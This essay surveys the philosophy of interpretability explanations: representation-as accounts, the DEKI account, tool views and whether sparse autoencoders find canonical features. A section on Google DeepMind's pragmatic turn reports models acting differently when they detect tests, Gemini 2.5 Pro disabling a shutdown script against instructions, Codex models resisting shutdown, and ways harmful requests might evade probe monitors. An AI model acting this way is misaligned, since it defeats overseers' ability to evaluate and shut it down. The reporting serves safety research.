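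Giere's *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) makes a stronger claim, about what scientists can know. He begins with colour vision. People with three kinds of colour receptor see differences between surfaces that people with two kinds miss, but it would be odd to say that either group sees the colours the surfaces have apart from any viewer. Giere thinks scientific instruments are similar. An infrared telescope and a gamma-ray telescope produce different images of the Milky Way because each responds to only one kind of radiation. He extends the point to theories, arguing that a scientist can legitimately claim at most that, according to some well-confirmed theory, the world is roughly such and such.

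Goodman goes further than any of them, arguing in *Ways of Worldmaking* that there are many worlds and that we make them with symbols. A review of his work in the New York Review of Books quotes his explanation that we make them "not with hands but with minds", or rather with languages and other symbol systems. The review's examples include the scientist's world, the world of Joyce's *Ulysses* and the common-sense world of trains and kitchens.

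The weaker claims don't entail any of the stronger ones. Perhaps we can only think about a planet under some aspect, but it doesn't follow that every truth about the planet is relative to a theory, let alone that the planet is made of symbols. Treating an interpretability explanation as representing the model as something requires only the claims of Frege, Searle and van Fraassen, which a thoroughgoing realist can accept.

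### The DEKI account

So far the view lacks an account of how to get from a representation to a claim about its target, which Nguyen and Frigg try to supply. They first separate the question of what makes something a representation of a target from the question of what makes it an accurate one. A shipbuilder with no plans of a ship might use an empty barrel to represent it, and the barrel would be a representation of the ship, though a bad one. The matching view mainly answers the question about accuracy, so it is less directly opposed to the representation-as view than it may seem. The two conflict only if matching is the *only* way for an explanation to be accurate.

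One traditional account says that a model represents its target by resembling it. In addition to facing Goodman's objections, this account makes misrepresentation impossible, since a model that failed to resemble its target would not represent it. A more careful version says that scientists *propose* that the model resembles its target in certain respects, and that the model is accurate if it does. This version allows for misrepresentation, because the proposed resemblance may not hold. It also fits Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace the outline of Winston Churchill as it crawls over sand. The trace does not represent Churchill, because nobody has proposed that it resembles him.

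Nguyen and Frigg's objection to the improved version comes from ship design. Suppose that a shipbuilder wants to know how powerful an engine a liner needs. She builds a model at one hundredth of the liner's length, tows it through a tank and measures the total resistance R_C. In the nineteenth century, the engineer William Froude divided this into friction and the resistance from making waves:

R_C = R_F + R_W.

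Froude had dragged planks with various surfaces through water and derived a formula for the friction. With this formula, the shipbuilder can calculate the model's friction and subtract it from its total resistance, which leaves the model's wave resistance, for example 0.5 newtons.

The natural assumption is that she should tow the model at the liner's speed, but Froude found that this gives the wrong pattern of waves. The patterns are the same only when the speeds V are related to the lengths L by

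V_model / V_ship = √(L_model / L_ship).

To learn about the liner at 10 metres per second, she has to tow the model at 1 metre per second. At these speeds, wave resistance is proportional to the amount of water displaced, Δ:

R_W(ship) = (Δ_ship / Δ_model) × R_W(model).

Displacement grows with the cube of length, so the liner's wave resistance is a million times the model's, or 500,000 newtons. Multiplying by the scale of 100 instead would give 50 newtons. She then uses the plank formula again to add the liner's friction.

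Nguyen and Frigg concede that the model must have the liner's shape and make the same waves. But the shipbuilder gets the right answer by relying on specific differences between the model and the ship, and the word "resemblance" doesn't describe how she uses them.

Nguyen and Frigg also reject Mauricio Suárez's *inferential* account. It holds that a model represents a target if its "representational force" points to the target and competent, informed people can draw inferences about the target from it. The towing tank meets both conditions, but Suárez deliberately leaves the inferences unexplained. Nguyen and Frigg quote Gabriele Contessa's complaint that this makes the inferences as mysterious as soothsaying. An account for interpretability should explain them, because when researchers use a feature label, they most need to know which inferences they may draw from it.

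Nguyen and Frigg call their own account DEKI, after its four conditions. A model M, which consists of an object and an interpretation of that object, represents a target T if and only if it meets all four conditions.

- *Denotation*: M denotes T. Parts of M may also denote parts of T.
- *Exemplification*: M exemplifies some features Z1, …, Zm.
- *Keying-up*: M comes with a key K, which associates those features with others: K({Z1, …, Zm}) = {Y1, …, Yl}.
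- *Imputation*: the user of M ascribes at least one of the features Y1, …, Yl to T.

In the ship example, the small hull denotes the liner and exemplifies a wave resistance of 0.5 newtons. The key, which is the equation with the displacements, converts this to 500,000 newtons. The shipbuilder imputes that resistance to the liner, and her representation is accurate in this respect if the liner has it.

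The interpretation of the object is separate from the key. The economists Phillips and Newlyn used a machine with pipes and tanks as a model of an economy. Interpreting the flow of water as a flow of money, perhaps with one litre standing for a million units of an imaginary currency, gave them a model economy. Real economies are more complicated than the machine, so Phillips and Newlyn also needed a key to specify which features of the model economy carry over to a real one, and how precisely.

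Nguyen and Frigg leave the key to be specified case by case. One kind they describe, the *limit key*, suits descriptions that are exactly right only in an extreme case. For example, a stunt planner calculates a car's jump over a half-open bridge as if there were no air. If the car's path approaches the calculated one as air resistance shrinks towards zero, and matches it at zero, the limit is *regular*. She can then infer that the real path will be close to her calculation as long as air resistance is small. If the path at zero differs from the one approached as air resistance shrinks, the limit is *singular*, and a small amount of air could make a large difference.

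The French-wine unit, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), shows how such a key would work for a network. "Both are present" is exactly right when each input is 0 or 1. If each input is within a small distance δ of 0 or 1, rounding both changes their sum by at most 2δ. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the description is wrong by at most 2δ. At (0.95, 0.95), the description implies an output of 1 and the unit gives 0.9. A limit key therefore turns "both are present" into the true claim that, for inputs within 0.05 of 0 or 1, the output is within 0.1 of what a logic gate would give.

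A different unit outputs 1 if its inputs add up to 2 or more and 0 otherwise. "Both are present" is also exactly right for this unit when the inputs are 0 or 1. But if the second input is 1, the unit outputs 0 for every first input below 1, even 0.99 or closer, so the limit is singular. The description is equally accurate for both units at the corners, but it supports useful inferences about nearby inputs only for the earlier unit.

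### The label "Texas"

Nguyen and Frigg do not discuss feature labels, and nobody else seems to have published a DEKI analysis of one, so the details of the following application are open to dispute.

Suppose that latent 4,117 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has the label "Texas". Below the label is a page of the twenty passages, from a sample of 100,000, on which the latent was most active. The object is this page, and its interpretation includes the convention that darker shading on a word means the latent was more active there.

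The page denotes the latent, not Texas, although the word "Texas" by itself does denote Texas. A dictionary of such pages represents the network part by part, with one page for each latent. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls models whose elements each encode some aspect of a phenomenon *elementwise* representations, and argues that machine-learning models are not elementwise representations of the world. Even if that is right, the dictionary can still represent the network part by part.

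The page denotes a latent, which belongs to the autoencoder, but the researcher usually wants to learn about the target model. Similarly, the features in the diagram of the Dallas example belonged to a substitute network, so a page for one of them denotes part of that network. The page's user needs a further reason to apply what she learns to the original model.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, discuss a similar ambiguity in LIME, a method that approximates a network with a simpler model near a particular input and lists the features that mattered most there. An engineer may read the list as an explanation of the network's decision. A scientist who trusts the network's predictions may read the same list as a clue to a mechanism in the world. The two readings have different targets, and different evidence would show each to be wrong.

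The passages are the samples, and all twenty might share many properties, such as being in English, coming from news reports, mentioning a place, containing a capital T and being about Texas. The label directs the reader to one of these properties, just as a sign above a tray of swatches shows customers that they are samples of colour. The label would be no use without the passages, because "Texas" could refer to being about the state, containing its name or mentioning cities such as Dallas. The label would also be wrong if half the passages were about Ohio.

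The key has to turn "these passages are about Texas" into a claim about the latent. Pages of this kind rarely include an explicit key, and at least four keys are possible.

| Key | What the user imputes to the latent | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Its twenty highest activations in this sample were on these passages | A higher activation elsewhere in the sample |
| One-way | When its activation is above 8, the text is about Texas | A strong response to a passage about Ohio |
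| Two-way | Its activation is above 8 when the text is about Texas, and only then | The same, or a passage about Texas with no response |
| Use | The model uses it to carry the information that Texas is relevant | Changing it makes no difference to answers about Texas |

The choice of key can matter more than the choice of label. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 passages are about Texas, and that the latent's activation exceeds 8 on 200 passages, 190 of them about Texas. On the one-way key, the label is right for 95 per cent of the passages where the latent is strongly active. On the two-way key, it is badly wrong, because the latent misses 810 of the 1,000 passages about Texas. Two researchers could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether "Texas" is a good label, just because they were using different keys.

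Imputation means that the user attributes one of these properties to the latent. The page directly supports the claim in the first row and gives some evidence for the second. It gives little evidence for the third, because a list of the strongest responses leaves out the passages about Texas on which the latent was inactive. It also can't establish the claim about use, which the experiment that swapped Texas for California tests much more directly.

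### How a representation can be wrong

Goodman thinks that almost anything can stand for almost anything else. We can choose what stands for what, but the resulting representation can still be wrong. For example, someone at dinner might describe a battle using the pepper mill for the cavalry and the salt cellar for the infantry. If she puts the pepper mill to the left of the salt cellar, she claims that the cavalry were to the left of the infantry, which may be false.

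On the DEKI account, a representation is inaccurate when its target lacks a property that the user imputes to it. A user can therefore be wrong about latent 4,117 in more than one way. The page may show passages for latent 4,118 because of a numbering error. The passages may have more in common than the label describes, for example because all of them are about Texan oil companies. Or the page and label may be fine, but the user reads them with the two-way key when only the one-way key is right. Reporting that "the label is wrong" would not distinguish these mistakes, although each needs a different correction.

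A more serious worry is that users could choose a key that protects an explanation from failure. If the latent responds to a passage about Oklahoma, someone defending the explanation might say that in her key "Texas" means "Texas and nearby states". This would make her new claim true without making her original claim true. Users can avoid this problem by stating the key before they look at new passages, so that the label can turn out to be wrong. Boge and Mosig similarly argue that explanations of AI systems should be testable in the way that scientific explanations are.

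A key can also be too cautious. A key that turned every label into "this latent is sometimes active" would make nearly all labels accurate. DEKI allows such keys because it defines what a representation is without specifying what makes one worth having. The matching view handles this case better. Gauderis and colleagues require that someone be able to rebuild the latent's function from the explanation, and nobody could do that from "sometimes active".

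The ship example also improves on the matching view's answer to the alignment rule that did the clock network's adding itself and reported 14 for 9 + 5. The matching view rejected that rule for being too long. But Froude's key isn't simple either. It involves a square root, a separate formula for friction and multiplication by a million, and it would be wrong to replace it with a shorter key that gave 50 newtons.

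Froude's key is justified by observations of how resistance changes with size, which shipbuilders can check on other hulls. The rule that does the adding has no similar support. To defend it, a researcher would need evidence that something in the network depends on the total of 14, and not just on the two numbers from which her rule computes it. An alignment map, like a key, should have support that is independent of the explanation it is used to defend. Interpretability researchers have few keys as well tested as Froude's, so for now DEKI is more useful for finding what a label leaves unstated than for confirming that the label is accurate.

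### Realism, relativism and perspectives

Someone who accepts all this might still have two doubts about saying that an explanation represents a model "as" something. If the claims that a key yields are simply true, perhaps the explanation just describes the model as it is. If they are true only relative to a way of describing things, perhaps no explanation is better than another. Philosophers of science have had the same argument about Giere's perspectivism.

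In *Perspectivism, Inconsistent Models, and Contrastive Explanation* (2010), Anjan Chakravartty defends realism by arguing that what looks like a truth relative to a perspective can simply be a truth about a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, sugar is disposed to dissolve in water but not in oil. Anyone can know that it has both dispositions, so we don't conclude that it is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another.

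Many apparent conflicts between labels arise because the labels describe different ranges of a latent's activations. Suppose one team calls a latent "Texas" because it looked only at activations above 8, and another calls it "the American South-West" because it looked at everything above 1. Once each team states its threshold, both can be right. The latent responds strongly to Texas and weakly to the surrounding region, and these facts are not relative to either team. Chakravartty's argument seems correct in such cases. The representation-as view can accept it, because the view claims that an explanation selects and frames some of the facts, and those facts can be dispositions.

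Giere could reply that a scientist who describes a disposition also relies on some theory or instrument, so the description still depends on a perspective, though a different one. "Responds to text about Texas", for example, depends on how someone sorts passages by subject, and people will disagree about a biography of a Texan who lived in Paris. But their disagreement shows only that the claim is vague in borderline cases, not that the latent's response to the biography varies with who is sorting. That response is a number that any researcher with the weights can compute.

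Giere's reply to the charge of relativism is more convincing. A perspective limits which claims people can make but does not make them true. A person with normal colour vision can mistake a green car for a blue one under a street lamp, and an infrared telescope can have a fault. Observers can also compare perspectives. When quite different instruments detect the same object, that is good evidence that something is there, even though each responds to only some of its features.

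Goodman himself was closer to relativism, but he thought that there are wrong versions of the world as well as right ones. In *Ways of Worldmaking* he describes his position as a "radical relativism under rigorous restraints". His example of the predicate "grue" shows how much he thinks is up to us. Something is *grue* if we observe it before a certain date and find it green, or if we don't and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Goodman thinks that we use "green" for predictions because the word has a long history of successful use, not because the two predicates differ in principle.

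A researcher could construct the same kind of label for latent 4,117 by saying that it detects "Texas in the passages examined so far, and Oklahoma in all others". Her twenty passages fit this label as well as they fit "Texas". If Goodman is right, her preference for "Texas" reflects which words people are used to projecting. But the latent's activation on the next passage about Oklahoma does not depend on which label she chooses. One can therefore accept Goodman's puzzle about predicates without accepting that researchers make the latent by describing it.

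Perspectivism is hardest to defend when two accounts contradict each other. Physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid and as particles arranged in shells, and it can't literally be both. Michela Massimi, who defends a realist form of perspectivism, replies in *Perspectival Modeling* (2018) that this objection assumes each model is a claim about what its target is actually like. Scientists use some models instead to explore what is possible and narrow down the options, and a set of incompatible models can be good for this. In *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), she adds that claims made from one perspective must be open to assessment from others, so a group of scientists cannot settle the success of its claims by its own standards alone.

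Massimi's reply helps with interpretability research in its early stages. A team that doesn't know how a network does addition might well develop the clock explanation and the ordinary-addition explanation side by side, to see what each predicts. But the reply doesn't justify keeping both as explanations of the finished network. Nor does it justify keeping both of the contradictory accounts that open Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper. If those accounts really conflict on the same inputs and at the same level of detail, a defender of representation-as has to accept, as a defender of the matching view would, that at least one is mistaken.

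Chakravartty's paper also suggests a way to separate what depends on the researcher from what doesn't. He proposes that we learn from inconsistent models the answers to contrastive questions about what a thing is like, where the answer depends on the contrast. One researcher may ask what latent 4,117 responds to as opposed to other American states, and the answer is Texas. Another may ask what it responds to as opposed to cookery and sport, and "places in the South-West" is a better answer. The researchers chose their contrasts to suit their interests, but the latent's activations determine whether their answers are correct.

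## The view that an explanation is a tool judged by its use

On the representation-as view, researchers' interests help determine what an explanation claims, but not whether the claim is true. The tool view gives those interests a larger role. It requires an explanation only to be useful for prediction, control or communication. Joshi and colleagues call this *instrumental adequacy* and distinguish it from *ontological faithfulness*, which means accurately describing what is really in the model. Suppose researchers can make a model more or less deceptive by changing a "deception feature" they have found. The feature is instrumentally adequate for controlling deception, but it is ontologically faithful only if it corresponds to something the model really computes with. Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability researchers often claim faithfulness when they have shown only usefulness.

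One of their examples is BERT, an early language model from Google. Researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, to recognise nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. It was right more than 97 per cent of the time, but this does not show that BERT itself uses parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that similar probes can also learn labels assigned at random, and Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe extracts a property is not correlated with the property's importance to the model's task.

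Whether an explanation is adequate as a tool depends on the job. The probe is a good tool for tagging the words in a text even if BERT never uses the information the probe extracts, but in that case it doesn't help someone who wants to change BERT's predictions.

The tool view resembles older views in philosophy. Van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* holds that a scientific theory only has to get observable things right, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone could use SAE features in the same spirit, without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. The parallel is imperfect, because van Fraassen was cautious about things nobody can observe, whereas researchers can read every activation, though they can't directly see whether a pattern of activation is a unit that the model uses. The pragmatists William James and John Dewey judged ideas by their practical consequences,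 an approach on which two explanations are equivalent if they support all the same predictions and interventions.

### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often use descriptions they know to be false, such as a calculation of a car's jump that ignores air resistance. Philosophers call these deliberate distortions *idealisations*, and Joshi and colleagues cite Angela Potochnik's work on them when defining instrumental adequacy. Oh and Jin (2026) report in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that Potochnik and others disagree about what idealisations are but agree that their value should not be measured by their accuracy. An idealisation is justified if it reveals something about its target that would otherwise be hard to see. By this standard, an explanation of a network can include falsehoods, but only if they help reveal something about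 the network.

Fleisher, in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), uses this view to defend LIME, which approximates a network near one input. Critics object that LIME's simple model runs a different algorithm from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so it merely rationalises the network's decisions. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their targets, yet people learn a great deal from them. A related conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), adds that LIME omits causally unimportant features and highlights the patterns that determine the output, and that this helps people without technical training. If LIME does this, its simplifications are legitimate. But the argument does not support explanations that highlight features with no influence on the output, even if readers find them helpful.

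In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez discusses *surrogate models*, which are simpler models trained to give roughly the same output as a network for most inputs. He compares the simplest ones, such as short decision trees, to the toy models that scientists use to get a basic grasp of a complicated phenomenon. Suppose a hospital's network estimates diabetes risk from forty measurements, and a tree that asks only about blood sugar, weight and age gives the same verdict for 93 patients in 100. A patient can use the tree to work out roughly what would change the network's verdict. She can't conclude that the network considers those three things in that order, because the tree imitates only the network's outputs and carries no information about its algorithm. For Páez, she still understands the network to the extent that she can use it and draw inferences about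 it. Researchers therefore need to test trees on users to find out when a tree is too big to help.

John Zerilli likewise defends giving up some realism to make explanations intelligible. On his view, an explanation can be acceptable even if nobody has a fuller account of the network's computation to back it up.

In Nyrup and Robinson's *explanatory pragmatism*, how good an explanation is depends on its audience. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis and an engineer looking for a bug need to draw different inferences, so no single explanation of the network is best for both. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) summarises a 2026 revision of the framework, which describes explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation. The framework gives a good reason to offer the doctor and the engineer different explanations, but not to tell either of them something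 false.

It also matters whose goal sets the standard. Suppose a lender's network rejects applicants mainly because of their postcodes, but the lender tells them the reasons were income and savings. This explanation works very well for reducing complaints but badly for an applicant who saves for a year and applies again. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) distinguishes idealisations from deceptive explanations like this one. Sullivan is responding partly to Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

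Showing that an explanation contains errors isn't enough to discredit it, but its defenders can't excuse every error as an idealisation. Sullivan defines idealisations as intentional distortions. The diabetes tree is wrong for seven patients in a hundred, and nobody chose those errors. They are a by-product of fitting the tree, and a patient can't tell from the tree whether it is wrong about her.

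### Pragmatic interpretability at Google DeepMind

Disappointing results have led some interpretability researchers to a similar view. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models. They expected that a probe using only a few SAE latents would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe using the whole activation.

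The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained *jailbreaks*, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not in the training set. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

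The team could not tell why the latents did worse. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. Either way, the result gave them a reason to use ordinary probes for this job. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also match SAEs on jobs where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as spotting low-quality datasets.

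At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, and now aimed to solve particular problems in making advanced AI safe. One reason it gave was that models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as acting differently when they detect a test. Progress on reverse-engineering had also been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with large models and long chains of reasoning. SAEs still failed to reproduce part of the activations. Networks also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes the results of such interventions hard to interpret. The team did not rule out that reverse-engineering would eventually work, but now considered it one of several possible approaches.

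The team also changed how it measured progress. It spent much of 2024 building SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, but it could not say what a smaller reconstruction error meant for anything else. It now recommends *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on today's models that indicate progress towards a more distant goal. It also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on these tasks.

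The leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0 per cent of cases on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team calculated a *steering vector*, the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations to make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening in the model was very incomplete.

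Another investigation explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. On the tool view, this explanation succeeds even though it identifies no feature or circuit.

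### What success is evidence of

The tool view and the representation-as view have a common background. Páez, for example, relies on Giere's and Suárez's accounts of representation, which also emphasise users and their purposes. But on the tool view, an explanation is good because it does its job. On the representation-as view, success is instead evidence that the model has the properties the explanation attributes to it, and this evidence can mislead.

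Smith and colleagues' experiment nearly supplied an example of a false but useful label. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which differed in accidental ways, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The team noticed this with the help of SAEs and removed the differences. Suppose that they had not noticed, that all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones ended in brackets, and that someone had found a latent that responded only to final brackets and labelled it "harmful intent". The latent would have separated the two datasets perfectly, so for someone who only wanted to sort those datasets, the label would have been as good as a true one. A defender of representation-as would say that the label was still false, because the latent responded to punctuation.

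Usefulness and truth are hard to separate when an explanation is used to find something out. Even someone who cares only about results then has to care whether the explanation is true. Anthropic, for example, wanted to measure how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind notes that the steering vector might also have contained concepts related to bad behaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. If it did happen, the 8 per cent figure doesn't measure what Anthropic wanted to measure.

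### Will the tool work on new cases?

The main objection to the tool view is that success on the tested cases gives no reason to expect success on new ones, unless the tool captures something about the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues apply this objection to proxy tasks, arguing that success on one supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same task but fail at the real goal. The bracket latent would sort the two datasets but would be useless on requests that ended differently. Joshi and colleagues also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

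The objection is too strong as a general claim. If a probe correctly sorts 970 of 1,000 prompts chosen at random from a chat service, its owner has good reason to expect it to sort about 97 per cent of tomorrow's prompts correctly, provided they are of the same kinds, even if she doesn't know how it works. Doctors likewise had good reason to prescribe aspirin decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The objection is much more convincing when the new cases differ in kind from the tested ones. Google DeepMind expects to face this situation, since it studies today's models to prepare for very different ones. After DeepMind explained Gemini's behaviour, for example, Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt said that shutdown took precedence.

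An explanation can also fail when it is put to a new use, even if the cases stay the same. Many scientists explain a network in order to learn about the phenomenon it predicts, and Oh and Jin argue that the explanation can't do this by itself, however good it is. Suppose that a network predicts storms perfectly from several instruments, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on the barometer, which does not cause storms. The explanation shows how the network makes its predictions, but neither it nor the accuracy of those predictions shows that the weather works in the same way. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can at most suggest hypotheses about the world, and only when independent theory or experiments give reason to take those hypotheses seriously.

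The pragmatists at Google DeepMind accept that proxy tasks can mislead. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continually looking for ways the task differs from the goal, testing on different kinds of input, and replacing the task when it stops tracking the goal. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, if a single direction in activation space controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers can check whether it does.

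They can also point out that a mechanistic explanation has to generalise too. Someone who has confirmed a circuit on one set of prompts still has to find out whether the model uses it on others. The team had expected the more interpretable probe to generalise better, but the ordinary probe did.

This reply is convincing about what makes a tool work. The ordinary probe's success on unfamiliar jailbreaks was probably not luck, so the probe had presumably detected something in the activations that accompanies harmful intent in both old and new prompts. But the team didn't need to know what it was. A pragmatist can therefore agree that a tool must detect something in the mechanism to work on new kinds of case, but deny that its users must be able to describe it.

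The reply is weaker when users can't test the new cases in advance. Users who know what a probe responds to can predict that it will miss, say, a harmful request split into two innocent-looking halves, while users who know only its record have to think of that case and try it. When the probe monitors a deployed model, the people most likely to think of that case first are those trying to get a harmful request past the probe.

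## Does a model have one correct list of features?

Defenders of the matching view need to know whether a model has one correct list of features, though engineers who only want a probe to catch harmful requests do not. If a model builds its activations from a fixed set of units, then a list of those units is correct, and any other list is wrong or incomplete. If there are several equally good ways to divide the activations, a researcher who lists features is selecting one of them, as we would expect on the representation-as view, and has to explain why she chose it.

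Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the conditions that one correct list would have to meet. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find one correct list of a model's features. Some wanted to go through the whole list and confirm, for example, that the model would never lie. Lewis Smith (2024) spelled out the assumptions behind this plan in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith calls a direction in activation space an *atom* if it does a specific job in the model. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents some or many of its features as atoms, and the strong version is that it represents all or nearly all of them that way.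 The *strong feature hypothesis* adds to the strong version the assumption that each atom stands for one thing that people can understand in isolation. If this is true, a long enough list of atoms would describe everything the model computes.

Smith accepts the weak version because researchers have found many such directions. But these examples don't show that nearly everything works this way, and he gives several reasons to doubt that it does.

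- It is unclear what a simple concept is. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler than "dog" or more complex.
- Some atoms might have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output.
- A system can know something without containing a statement of it. A chess program may prefer a move because of a search 200 moves deep, and there may be no place in the program where its reasons are written down. Smith takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.
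- A large enough dictionary could give every training example an entry of its own, which would be a perfect catalogue and explain nothing.

Only the objection about very large dictionaries bears directly on whether the list is unique. The objections about dogs and counters concern the contents of atoms, and a model could have exactly one list of vehicles even if nobody could label them. The chess example suggests that a list of atoms would be incomplete. Smith later wrote that he should have said more confidently that the hypothesis was wrong. He considers it more defensible without the assumption about human understanding, and the matching view requires only that version at this stage.

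### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose that a layer of a model produces just two numbers. For passages about French wine it produces (2, 2), and for passages about other wine it produces (2, 0). Dictionary A has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which we could label "wine" and "French". Dictionary B has (1, 1)/√2, which we could label "French wine", and (1, −1)/√2, which corrects for wine that isn't French. Both dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly:

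(2, 2) = 2·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = 2√2·(1, 1)/√2

(2, 0) = 2·(1, 0) = √2·(1, 1)/√2 + √2·(1, −1)/√2

Neither dictionary makes any errors, so SAE training can favor one over the other only for using fewer active entries. Dictionary A needs two entries for French wine and one for other wine, and dictionary B needs the reverse. If 80 per cent of the passages are about French wine, A uses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 entries on average and B uses 1.2. If only 20 per cent are, A uses 1.2 and B uses 1.8.

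| Dictionary | Average active entries, 80% French wine | Average active entries, 20% French wine |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| B: (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A with (1, 1)/√2 added | 1 | 1 |

The model is the same in both columns, and only the researcher's collection of passages differs. Adding (1, 1)/√2 to dictionary A lowers the average to 1 in both columns, because each kind of passage then has its own entry. But the new entry treats a combination of features as a single feature, and no passage activates the entry for "French" any more. So the description chosen by the rule "use as few entries as possible" depends on the corpus and the dictionary size.

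Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one to represent the same blue square.

A defender of matching can reply that two kinds of passage are too few. If the corpus also had passages about French cheese, with the activation (0, 2), dictionary B would need a negative amount of (1, −1)/√2 to rebuild them, and standard SAEs don't allow negative amounts. The defender can also point to how the model's later layers use the two numbers. If those layers respond to "French" whether or not the passage is about wine, that is a reason, independent of the corpus, to consider dictionary A the model's own.

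### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues searched real SAEs for features that small dictionaries leave out and for combinations of features that large ones store as single units. They used eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

The first method was *stitching*, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures how well the result rebuilds the activations. The error falls if a latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and rises if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE rebuilt activations particularly badly on passages that activated this latent.

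To look for stored combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE*, which breaks down the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of a model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries for a dictionary of 49,152 directions. It used about four entries for each direction and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. It broke the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

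The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones store combinations. The meta-SAE left almost half the variance unexplained, so the Einstein latent may contain something those parts don't capture. Dividing a direction into parts also doesn't show that the model ever uses them separately. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that building larger SAEs will eventually complete the list, because the larger ones may be merging units as well as finding new ones. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

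### Changing the seed, the settings and the data

A researcher can give reasons for choosing a dictionary size, but not for choosing a random seed, which sets the numbers an SAE starts training from. If the list of features depends on the seed, not everything on the list can be a fact about the model.

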